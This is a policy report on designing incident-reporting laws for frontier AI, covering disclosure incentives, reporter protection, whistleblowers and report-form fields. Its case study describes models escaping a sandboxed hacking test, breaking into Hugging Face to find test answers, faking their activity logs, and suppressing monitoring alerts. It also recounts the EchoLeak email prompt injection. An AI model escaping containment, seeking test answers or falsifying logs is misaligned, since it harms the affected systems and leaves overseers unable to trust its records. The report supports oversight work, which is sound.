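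The notices have often been poor evidence, and some arrive very late. Yahoo learned in 2014 that hackers had taken data on hundreds of millions of accounts but didn't tell investors until 2016. The SEC fined the company formerly known as Yahoo $35 million.

**Vague notices** are more common and harder to punish. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) examined 161 data breach notices sent to US consumers and rated 97% of them difficult or fairly difficult to read. Many left unclear whether the recipient's data had been taken. Disclosures to investors can be vague too. In 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing its cybersecurity risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions, and fined three other companies about $1 million each for misleading disclosures.

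Tight deadlines and the threat of a fine can also produce **too many notices**. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, James Dipple-Johnstone, deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach didn't need reporting. In the US, some companies filed under the SEC's new rule before deciding whether an incident was material. In 2024, Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of corporate filings, asked them to use a different section of the form for these incidents so that investors could tell which ones were material.

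An AI law could copy the GDPR's internal record by requiring companies to write down each incident they do not report and the reason. A company that had recorded an incident could not later claim that it never considered reporting it. If the reason was untrue, the company would also have made a false statement, which is easier to prove than a failure to report.

### Laws that let the reporter decide whether it is covered

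New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of a disclosure law under which staying silent carries almost no risk. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates must get an independent audit of the tools for race and sex bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and can rise to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

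*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might think its tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. The paper calls this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

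The audits that employers did publish may also be unrepresentative. A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a hiring process as suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group, and nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 80%. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results also had a strong reason to decide that the law did not cover them, because publishing a bad ratio invites a discrimination lawsuit. In the model, *L* is large and *p* is close to zero.

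The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that *p* was low. The city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. When the auditors tested the city's telephone helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

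California had a similar experience with its own agencies, although they had no customers to lose and faced no fines. A 2023 law requires the state's technology department to list every "high-risk" automated system that state agencies use, meaning one that helps make or replaces important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, education or criminal justice. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies replied to the first survey, and none reported a high-risk system.

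California wrongly reported that its state government used no high-risk AI. The state's prisons had used a program called COMPAS for at least a decade to score inmates' risk of reoffending, and another system had paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020 on suspicion of fraud. In CalMatters' *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government*, the state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, said that the department knew only what agencies told it and that each agency had to interpret the law for itself.

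The second survey, described in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), found six systems in use, including COMPAS and a tool for detecting fraudulent unemployment claims. According to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*, the department said the number rose because it evaluated agencies more thoroughly, meeting with them and asking about their systems.

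That explanation is only partly convincing. The department's published procedure describes interviews with agencies that had listed a high-risk system. Six of the ten agencies that initially listed one later withdrew it, with the department's agreement. The department can use such interviews to remove systems that don't belong on the list, but not to find systems that agencies left off. The procedure describes no such interviews with the 165 agencies that submitted a survey and listed nothing. Clearer instructions and a year of embarrassing press coverage may have done as much as the interviews.

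California's agencies had little to gain by hiding COMPAS, so a model in which companies calculate whether to report does not explain the state's first result very well. The agencies probably read the definition narrowly or gave the survey little attention, and bigger fines would not necessarily fix either problem. A regulator running an AI reporting law would do better to pick some of the companies that reported nothing and ask to see how they reached that answer.

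Narrow readings are a common tactic among companies too. Wei and Heim report that when the road safety regulator's requirements for handing over documents about defects were unclear, US carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers, and denied that the problems affected safety. One later recalled its cars for exactly the problems the regulator had identified.

### How aviation protects people who report

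In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish pilots or airlines, took over handling reports in 1976 as a **neutral recipient**. Wei and Heim credit this arrangement with building trust in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has received more than two million reports.

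NASA also **removes identities**, so its database contains no names. The reporting form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, send it back and keep no copy.

A pilot who reports also gets **limited immunity**. Suppose the FAA learns from radar data that a pilot flew into restricted airspace. It can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot can show the stamped strip and meets these conditions:

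- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it
- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the past five years.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached, so a pilot can't use a report to escape responsibility for either. The immunity covers only the pilot's penalty and doesn't protect the airline from a lawsuit by a passenger.

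EU Regulation 376/2014 shows that a government can combine such protection with a legal duty to report. Pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others must report listed types of safety event within 72 hours, and their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. Authorities may not record individuals' names in their databases or use the reports to assign blame, and employers may not punish staff for what they reported. Governments generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it, though national criminal law still applies. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or people who seriously disregarded an obvious risk and failed badly in their professional duty of care.

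Copying the American aviation system in other industries has not always worked. The US railway regulator set up a confidential programme for reporting near misses, also run by NASA. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral recipient were evidently not enough to persuade most companies that joining was worthwhile.

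### Protection for a handful of companies

The anonymous part of this system is a poor fit for frontier AI because there are so few large developers. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and any of them could have written an account of a missed altitude instruction. If a model broke out of a hacking test and entered a software host's servers, and the host had spoken publicly about the intrusion, readers could identify the developer from a report of the incident even with every name removed.

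Wei and Heim raise other doubts. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of aviation's other reporting programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI. A close, cooperative relationship between a regulator and so few companies could also let the companies shape the regulator's decisions.

California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't regulate AI, but it isn't neutral the way NASA is. It can pass a company's report to the Attorney General, and SB 53 doesn't stop the Attorney General from using the report to sue that company.

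Reporting also carries security risks. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered 23 experts' views on reporting attacks on AI agents. A useful report might contain the agent's memory, messages and permissions, and the data it could reach. The experts warned that this material could leak and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. A company has good reason to withhold details from an agency that can't keep them safe.

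Restricting how reports can be used against these companies would suit them better than anonymity, because it works even when everyone knows who filed. The US already does this in CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The law generally bars government bodies from taking enforcement action against a company using information obtained solely from its report, and it bars litigants from using the report itself as evidence. Both can still use facts they discover independently.

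A drafter of an AI law could adapt this as follows:

- The state may not use a report, or evidence it would not have found without the report, to fine the company for the incident described.
- The protection applies only if the company files on time and answers the agency's follow-up questions.
- It does not apply to deliberate violations, false statements, ignored warnings or incidents that seriously injure someone.
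- Victims can still sue.

Waiving state penalties for companies that report could have a large effect on incentives. In the earlier example, a liability of $20 million raised the extra cost needed from $49 million to $229 million. If $15 million of that liability were state penalties and the law waived them for companies that reported, the extra cost needed would fall to $79 million, because a company that hid the incident would still risk the full $20 million. The state would give up some penalties, but in most of these cases it would have collected nothing anyway because it would never have learned of the incident.

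The exception for ignored warnings will probably cause the most trouble. Almost any serious incident looks foreseeable afterwards, and a company that expects the state to argue that it was foreseeable will see little value in the protection. The European aviation rule handles this problem fairly well by requiring serious disregard of an obvious risk, which is much harder to prove than an ordinary mistake.

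### What followed OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI had no such protection when it announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A group of 15 states demanded information from the company (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena came as OpenAI was revealing more incidents, and a day after reports that the FTC was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

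Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its safety practices. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which both apply to all kinds of businesses. It is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants.

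If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. But a court could instead count each misleading communication. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related one on false advertising, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 misleading communications. An old consumer law could therefore cost an AI company far more than SB 53.

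The most important allegation for a disclosure law concerns the number of incidents. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of these cases public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's charge that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts and redacted messages.

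OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major AI lab had found. The steps he cited included detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

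One interpretation is that the lawsuit will discourage candour. According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that its internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later paper in which the company found that more capable models were harder to supervise. The count of 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably advise it to publish less and to tell investigators only what the law requires. In the model, the suit has raised *L* for every company considering a report.

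Others will see the suit as a sensible refusal to grant immunity in return for disclosure. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. The state also alleges that the company missed obvious signs of escaped agents in the weeks before. If disclosure protected companies from claims like these, they could run reckless tests and avoid liability by publishing a blog post whenever one went wrong. OpenAI also had little opportunity to stay silent, because Hugging Face had revealed the intrusion five days earlier and someone was already likely to trace it to OpenAI.

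The second argument is stronger for the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI would probably have had to admit whatever it expected from the state. The first is stronger for the other incidents, because outsiders might never have learned of most of the 80 cases, and other companies can still choose not to disclose incidents like these. The suit could also push companies toward fuller disclosure, since the state is treating OpenAI's partial disclosure as deception. A company might respond by disclosing everything or nothing, and disclosing nothing is much easier if no outsider knows about the incidents.

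A reporter-protection rule like the one outlined above, written in advance, would have made the choice clearer. OpenAI would have been protected for each incident it reported fully and on time, but not for any it left out. The state could still have sued over the Hugging Face breach if it had evidence that the company had ignored obvious warnings.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can raise the chance of discovery at lower cost than any inspector. Suppose 20 people at a company know about a concealed incident, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of telling the state. The chance that at least one of them tells is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 2%, the combined chance would be about 33%, and the extra cost the company in the original example would need to face if its concealment were exposed would fall from $49 million to about $14 million.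 In practice colleagues influence one another, so the real figures could be higher or lower.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people in the company about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors on the reports every quarter. From 2027, the Attorney General will publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, without names.

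*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to the bill that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may exclude a contractor who tests models, or an engineer who maintains the servers and notices strange traffic, even though they are at least as likely as the safety team to see an agent escape.

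The law's high harm thresholds also limit whistleblower protection. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If an incident like the Hugging Face breach isn't reportable, a company that keeps quiet about it hasn't broken the reporting rule, so an employee would have to argue that the incident revealed a catastrophic danger. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of any law, which helps if the agent may have committed a computer crime. But employees shouldn't have to work out which statute an agent broke before they can safely report an incident.

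The EU's protection is broader. Its whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, extends to contractors, former staff and job applicants. The European AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. A state could protect the same people and cover good-faith reports of any event in the near-miss categories, whether or not the company had to report it.

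The SEC's whistleblower rewards are harder to copy when fines are small. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Under SB 53, even 30% of the maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, which may be less than a year's pay for someone who risks a career in a very small industry. A state that wanted to offer rewards would need to set them separately from the fine, perhaps funding them with fees on developers like those New York and Illinois already charge.

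## Writing the report form

A company that reports an incident will usually answer the questions on the form and volunteer little else, especially if the state can use the report against it. The choice of questions therefore matters almost as much as the duty to report.

### California's four fields

SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to create a reporting mechanism for developers and members of the public. Counsel Stack's copy of the statute lists four things that it must include:

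- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved internal use of a frontier model.

The Office can use these answers to count incidents by month, legal category and whether they involved internal use. The question about internal use is useful because California's public transparency reports don't cover models that a company uses only in-house. The reasons for reporting also show how each company interprets the law, but a legislator would want to know much more.

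| Policy question | What the agency would also need |
|---|---|
| Are some models involved in more incidents than others? | The model's name and version |
| How quickly do developers notice incidents? | Separate dates for the start and the detection |
| Do automated monitors work? | Who or what noticed the incident |
| Does stricter isolation make escapes rarer? | How the developer had isolated the agent |
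| Could the same thing happen at another company? | The cause and the tools involved |
| Has the developer fixed the problem? | The changes it made and when |

Some developers will put these details in the short statement and others won't, so the Office couldn't compare companies even if every report were accurate.

The form has to be short partly because anyone can use it. Someone whose server was attacked by an AI agent can give a date and describe what happened, but may not know which model was responsible. The developer can look that up in minutes. With a separate form for developers, the state could ask them for more without discouraging everyone else from reporting.

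The four items appear to be a minimum, so the Office could probably add questions. But the statute doesn't clearly require developers to answer them, and a company that fears a lawsuit may leave them blank. A drafter can prevent this by listing the subjects in the statute and requiring developers to answer any question the agency asks about them.

### Four fuller forms

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in asking developers for causes. Signing it is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists nine items that a company must report about a serious incident. Seven are due in the initial report:

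- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- the company's response
- anything the company recommends that the authorities do.

The company must later add a root cause analysis and any related patterns in its monitoring data, such as near misses. The request for recommendations is unusual, and it is useful because the company may be the first to realise that other companies need a warning.

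The European Commission published a template for general-purpose models based on the nine items on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). act legal suggests the template should have had a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an analyst could count three reports on one incident as three incidents.

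A separate draft template, announced in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission asks for a product's EU database number, serial number and software version. These identifiers suit a product on the market, but an unreleased research model may have no database or serial number. The Commission asks open-ended questions about causes, such as "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definitive answers to the final report.

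The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, designed its form for anyone to use in any country. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its portal for product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept a criterion if it appeared in at least three of the four sources or added an essential detail, which left 29. Only seven are mandatory. According to *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a post on the OECD's website, these include a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to it.

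For frontier AI, this method is likely to miss a developer's most valuable information, which is what outsiders can't see. Criteria that recur in news databases and recall notices are likely to cover things outsiders can find out. Perset and colleagues accept that governments may want to ask people with privileged access for more detail about causes and mitigations.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from the Georgetown research centre CSET, takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes a form with nine components, and companies would have to complete all of them under a mandatory scheme. Under a voluntary scheme, the same form would have optional fields. Members of the public would get a shorter form. Unlike the EU's forms, the proposal treats near misses as reportable events in their own right, such as when a driverless car runs a stop sign with nobody else at the junction.

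| | California | EU Code | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reporters | Developers and the public | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Anyone | Companies, with a shorter form for the public |
| Dates | One | Start and end | Timing of the incident | Start and end |
| Model | No field | Model involved | Details of the model, its autonomy and its use | System card, model card and datasheet |
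| Harm | Only as a reason for reporting | Harm and victims | Type, severity and groups affected | Seven types and seven measures of severity |
| Cause | No field | Chain of events, then root cause | Link between system and incident, and contributing factors | Technical and other factors |
| Mandatory | All four fields | Seven items at first, all nine by the final report | Seven of 29 criteria | All nine components |

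CSET's list is the most thorough but would be hard to complete quickly. It includes an ethical impact assessment, and its measures of severity include how far the harm can be remedied. Sidhu and colleagues warn that reporters may not be able to judge this when they first file, and suggest making such fields optional or leaving them for a later report. The OECD's seven mandatory criteria are much easier to complete, but a developer that answered only those could leave out most of what an investigator needs.

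### Short notices first, causes later

An agency can get both speed and detail by collecting the report in stages. Under the EU Code, a company sends an initial report, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the company doesn't yet know something, it must record that in the report.

SB 53 requires only one report. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", but doesn't have to. A company could therefore report an escape on day 15, discover the cause on day 40 and lawfully withhold it.

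| Rule | Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
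| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The EU deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Companies get more time to report a death than a hack. A hack may still be spreading to other companies, so a fast warning can do more good.

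The Hugging Face breach shows what each deadline would produce. OpenAI knew by 21 July 2026 that its models were responsible. If each rule covered the breach and the deadlines ran from that date, New York would have received a report by 24 July, the EU by 26 July and California by 5 August. These initial reports might well have missed the faked logs, which an outside investigation revealed in late August. The EU Code would have required updates by 23 August and 20 September if the incident was still unresolved, so the finding should have appeared by the September update. California would have received it only if OpenAI chose to amend its report.

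A shorter deadline produces earlier warnings but more mistakes. If a company risks a fine for every early statement that turns out to be false, its lawyers will make the first report as vague as possible. To avoid this, Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that lets the reporter mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The law could also provide that an honest estimate is not a false statement if the company corrects it promptly.

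Companies may also delay reporting because they are unsure whether an incident meets the legal test. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems, addresses this problem for disruptions of critical infrastructure, which must be reported within two days if they are serious and irreversible. Under the guidance, a company that can't yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible should file an initial report anyway. An AI law could apply the same rule to an agent's suspected escape.

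The EU Code's final deadline depends on when the incident is resolved, and an incident counts as resolved only once the company has adopted corrective measures. A company that is slow to fix a problem therefore also gets longer to explain it. A drafter could require a full account of the causes within, say, six months, whether or not the company has fixed the problem.

### What to ask about AI agents

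A report on a chatbot's harmful answer may need little more than the question, the answer and the model's name. An agent might take thousands of steps, use several tools and pass work to other agents, and the mistake that matters could come at any point. *EchoLeak*, a 2025 security flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, let an attacker hide instructions in an email and get the assistant to reveal private data. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) found in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public notices described what the flaw allowed but left out the information needed to work out exactly why the agent complied.

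Ezell and colleagues group the causes of agent incidents into three types. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task or a web page containing malicious text. Cognitive errors are visible failures in the agent's work, such as overlooking an input or choosing a bad course of action. Ezell and colleagues use this term without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

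One incident can involve all three, and each calls for a different remedy. If an agent deletes a company's files, the developer might need to retrain it, the company might need to restrict its access, or both. An investigator who reads only that "the agent malfunctioned" can't tell which remedy is needed.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports include the exact version of the model and of the software around it. Developers update both often, so an incident may have started with a change made the day before, and the model's name alone wouldn't be enough to reproduce it. Ezell and colleagues also recommend including settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, unless these are sensitive.

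The form should ask separately which tools and permissions the agent had and which it used. An agent that had the password to a payment system but never used it presents a different risk from one that made a payment. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this difference between access and use with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they need. They also recommend recording whose identity the agent used for each action, and which person or agent gave it the task. Their list includes the authentication tokens themselves, but a report should only identify which credential the agent used, because the report could leak.

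They make a similar distinction for autonomy. A company's policy may require a person to approve every change to live software, but staff have let the agent run all night. The form should ask which approvals the design required and which ones people actually gave.

The **instructions** given to an agent matter because they can show whether it caused harm while doing as it was told. A developer whose agent breaks into a system after a user asks it to find any way in has a different problem from one whose agent breaks in while booking a flight. Full prompts may contain private information, so a company could summarise them in the report and keep the originals for investigators.

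A good question about safeguards allows at least four answers: the safeguard was on and worked, it was on but was defeated, it was switched off, or it was never installed. The EU Code's wording is "failures or circumventions" of safeguards. A company that read this literally might leave out a filter that its own staff had turned off, because the filter had neither failed nor been circumvented. OpenAI had turned off safeguards in this way before its models broke into Hugging Face.

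Time to detection is the gap between when an incident began and when the developer noticed it. It is one of the few measures of a developer's monitoring that an agency can calculate from two dates. An average can mislead because it leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed yet. A developer that improves its monitoring may discover several old incidents and appear to have become slower at detecting them, so the agency should compare incidents by the year they began as well as the year they were detected.

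Both papers' lists of fields are based on expert judgement and practice in other industries, not on a trial of competing forms. Pustozerova and colleagues focus on attacks against agents, though they say their description of an agent could also be used for incidents that an agent causes. An agency should expect to revise its first form, perhaps after asking investigators which answers they used.

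### How long to keep logs

Activity logs are too long and too sensitive to attach in full to every report. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies include redacted extracts and keep the complete records for investigators. The complete records would cover everything the model received and produced, including its written reasoning, plus the actions of the surrounding software and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. The written reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat, but it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, so investigators also need the record of what the agent did.

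Existing retention periods vary widely. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its policies. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The EU Code requires companies to keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years.

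If logs are kept only briefly by default, evidence can be deleted before anyone knows that it matters. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May 2026, well before the July breach of Hugging Face. A log from 15 May would have expired in mid-June under a 30-day rule, but would have lasted until mid-November under a six-month rule. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

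The strongest argument for deleting logs early is privacy, since they can contain users' messages, locations and account details. That argument is much weaker for a developer's internal tests, which may involve no customers. A law could therefore require developers to keep logs from tests of powerful agents for a year or more, with a shorter default for ordinary use. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. This may leave investigators with little evidence, so developers could refuse such agreements for the riskiest uses.

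Once a company suspects an incident, it should preserve the relevant logs, even if they are due for deletion, and avoid destroying evidence while fixing the problem. Under the European Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes, for example by updating software, overwriting training data or modifying log files. A frontier developer may need to shut down or patch an agent within minutes, so an AI law would do better to let the developer act at once, provided it first saves a copy of the system if it can do so safely.

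The developer should also keep at least one copy that agents can't alter, and state on the form which logs they could have changed.

### Fixed categories and free text

Fixed categories let an agency count incidents and compare companies, while free text lets a reporter describe something that nobody foresaw. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes by the same driverless vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. Categories such as "vehicle collision", "physical injury" and "unfamiliar conditions" might fit both crashes, though engineers would need to fix different things.

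Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. An answer such as "The system behaved unexpectedly" is uninformative because it is true of nearly every incident. A low-level log can be just as unhelpful. Pustozerova and colleagues contrast a record that an agent clicked on a certain part of a web page with one that it clicked the "approve" button. The form should ask for the second kind of description, with events listed in order and with times.

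Pustozerova and colleagues recommend avoiding narrative text in standardised reports to protect privacy. Categories can still identify a company if there are too many of them. If an agency published 60 reports a year, each with one of six event types, five kinds of tool and four levels of severity, there would be 120 possible combinations. If every combination were equally likely and the reports were independent, about 37 of the 60 would be the only report with their combination. Anyone who knew a little about one of these incidents could probably find it in the data and learn the rest.

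The agency should not make the confidential form less informative for this reason, because it can collect detailed answers and publish broader categories.

Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" on a list of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Changing the list every year would make trends hard to follow. An agency could solve much of this by keeping the original descriptions, numbering each version of the list, and recoding old reports when it adds a category. If the share of reports under "other" rises sharply, the list probably needs another category.

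### When two people classify the same report differently

A category is useful for comparison only if different people apply it the same way. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes because its founders assumed reasonable people could disagree about an incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

Some of this variety is helpful, because an agency can use one scheme to classify why an incident happened and another to classify what harm it caused. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish this from disagreement over definitions, which determine whether a company has to report at all. The OECD and the EU define an incident by harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database and CSET also include near misses. A form can record whether an event caused harm or was a near miss, but the totals won't be comparable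 if one country never collects near misses.

Reporters can interpret even basic fields differently. The "end date" of an incident could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The form should define the term next to the question and let reporters give a month if they don't know the day.

An agency can measure disagreement by having two people classify the same reports separately. This invented example covers 100 reports.

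| | Second coder: loss of control | Second coder: something else |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: loss of control | 5 | 7 |
| First coder: something else | 8 | 80 |

The coders agree on 85 reports, which sounds good. However, most of the reports aren't about loss of control, so two people choosing labels at random in the same proportions would agree often too. The first coder used the label for 12% of reports and the second for 13%, so chance agreement would be (0.12 × 0.13) + (0.88 × 0.87), or about 78%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

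**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is about 0.31. The coders' yearly totals, 12 and 13, are almost identical, but they agree on only five of the 20 incidents that either of them called loss of control. A legislator who read only the totals would not see this disagreement.

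The agency should run this test before it launches the form, using invented cases and real public ones. If the coders often disagree, the agency can replace a vague category with observable facts. It should also record the company's classification separately from the one agency staff assign, because a company may prefer the label that sounds least alarming.

### The Hugging Face breach on two forms

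OpenAI had no duty to report the breach to California, according to state officials. If it had filed anyway, the four required fields might have looked like this:

| California's field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 9 July 2026 |
| Why the incident qualifies | Possible deception of the developer that increased catastrophic risk |
| Short statement | During a hacking test, two models left an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers |
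| Internal use | Yes |

This is accurate, and it is enough for the state to know that something serious happened. But OpenAI could have completed the form without mentioning that the hacking lasted until 13 July, that only one of the two models was public, or that it had deliberately turned off some safeguards.

The fuller version below combines the EU Code's items with the questions about agents. "Unknown" marks details that are unclear from the public facts or that the state would need OpenAI's records to confirm.

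| Field | Entry from public facts | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | Hacking from 9 to 13 July 2026 | When the models first left the test environment |
| Detection | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July | When OpenAI first connected the intrusion with its test |
| Models | One public model and one unreleased research model, which was mainly responsible | Exact versions and settings |
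| Setting and instructions | A test of hacking ability; nobody told the models to leave the isolated environment | Full instructions |
| Tools and permissions | The models reached the internet, which the isolation should have prevented | Tools available, credentials used and identities used |
| Human approval | The models acted without being told to escape | Who was watching the test and what they could stop |
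| Safeguards | OpenAI had turned off those that block dangerous cyber activity; the isolation failed | Which monitors were running and what alerts they sent |
| Chain of events | Escape, internet access, about 17,600 hacking actions, entry into live systems | Complete sequence with times |
| Harm | No known injuries; unauthorised access and use of computing resources | Full cost and full extent of any data taken |
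| Cause | The models were looking for answers to the test | Why the isolation failed and what in training made this behaviour likely |
| Response | Public announcement and disclosure to the European AI Office | Complete list of technical changes and whether they worked |
| Logs | The agents faked parts of their activity logs | Which unaltered records survive |
| Related events | Irregular activity in May; the state alleges that OpenAI counted more than 80 escapes in tests | Which escapes had the same cause |

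The agency can use the blanks as a list of questions for its first call. The company will also need to file a later report, because some blanks take longer to fill. OpenAI could have supplied the model versions at once, but a reliable answer about training might have taken months.

The row on safeguards is the most useful for deciding whether the state should require stricter isolation. The isolation failed during a test in which OpenAI had removed other protections, so the incident is weak evidence about how often agents would escape with every safeguard on. It is stronger evidence that developers need better isolation when they remove safeguards for a test.

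### A core of 15 fields

A state could start with the following form for developers. For every serious incident, the developer would file a report within 15 days and a final report once it has investigated. If someone may be in immediate danger, it would also send a notice within 24 hours.

| Field | Reason to include it | First due |
|---|---|---|
| Report number, stage and contact | Links updates to the original and prevents double counting | 24 hours |
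| Whether the incident is continuing, and who needs a warning | Helps others limit the harm | 24 hours |
| Model name and version | Shows whether incidents cluster around one model or update | 24 hours |
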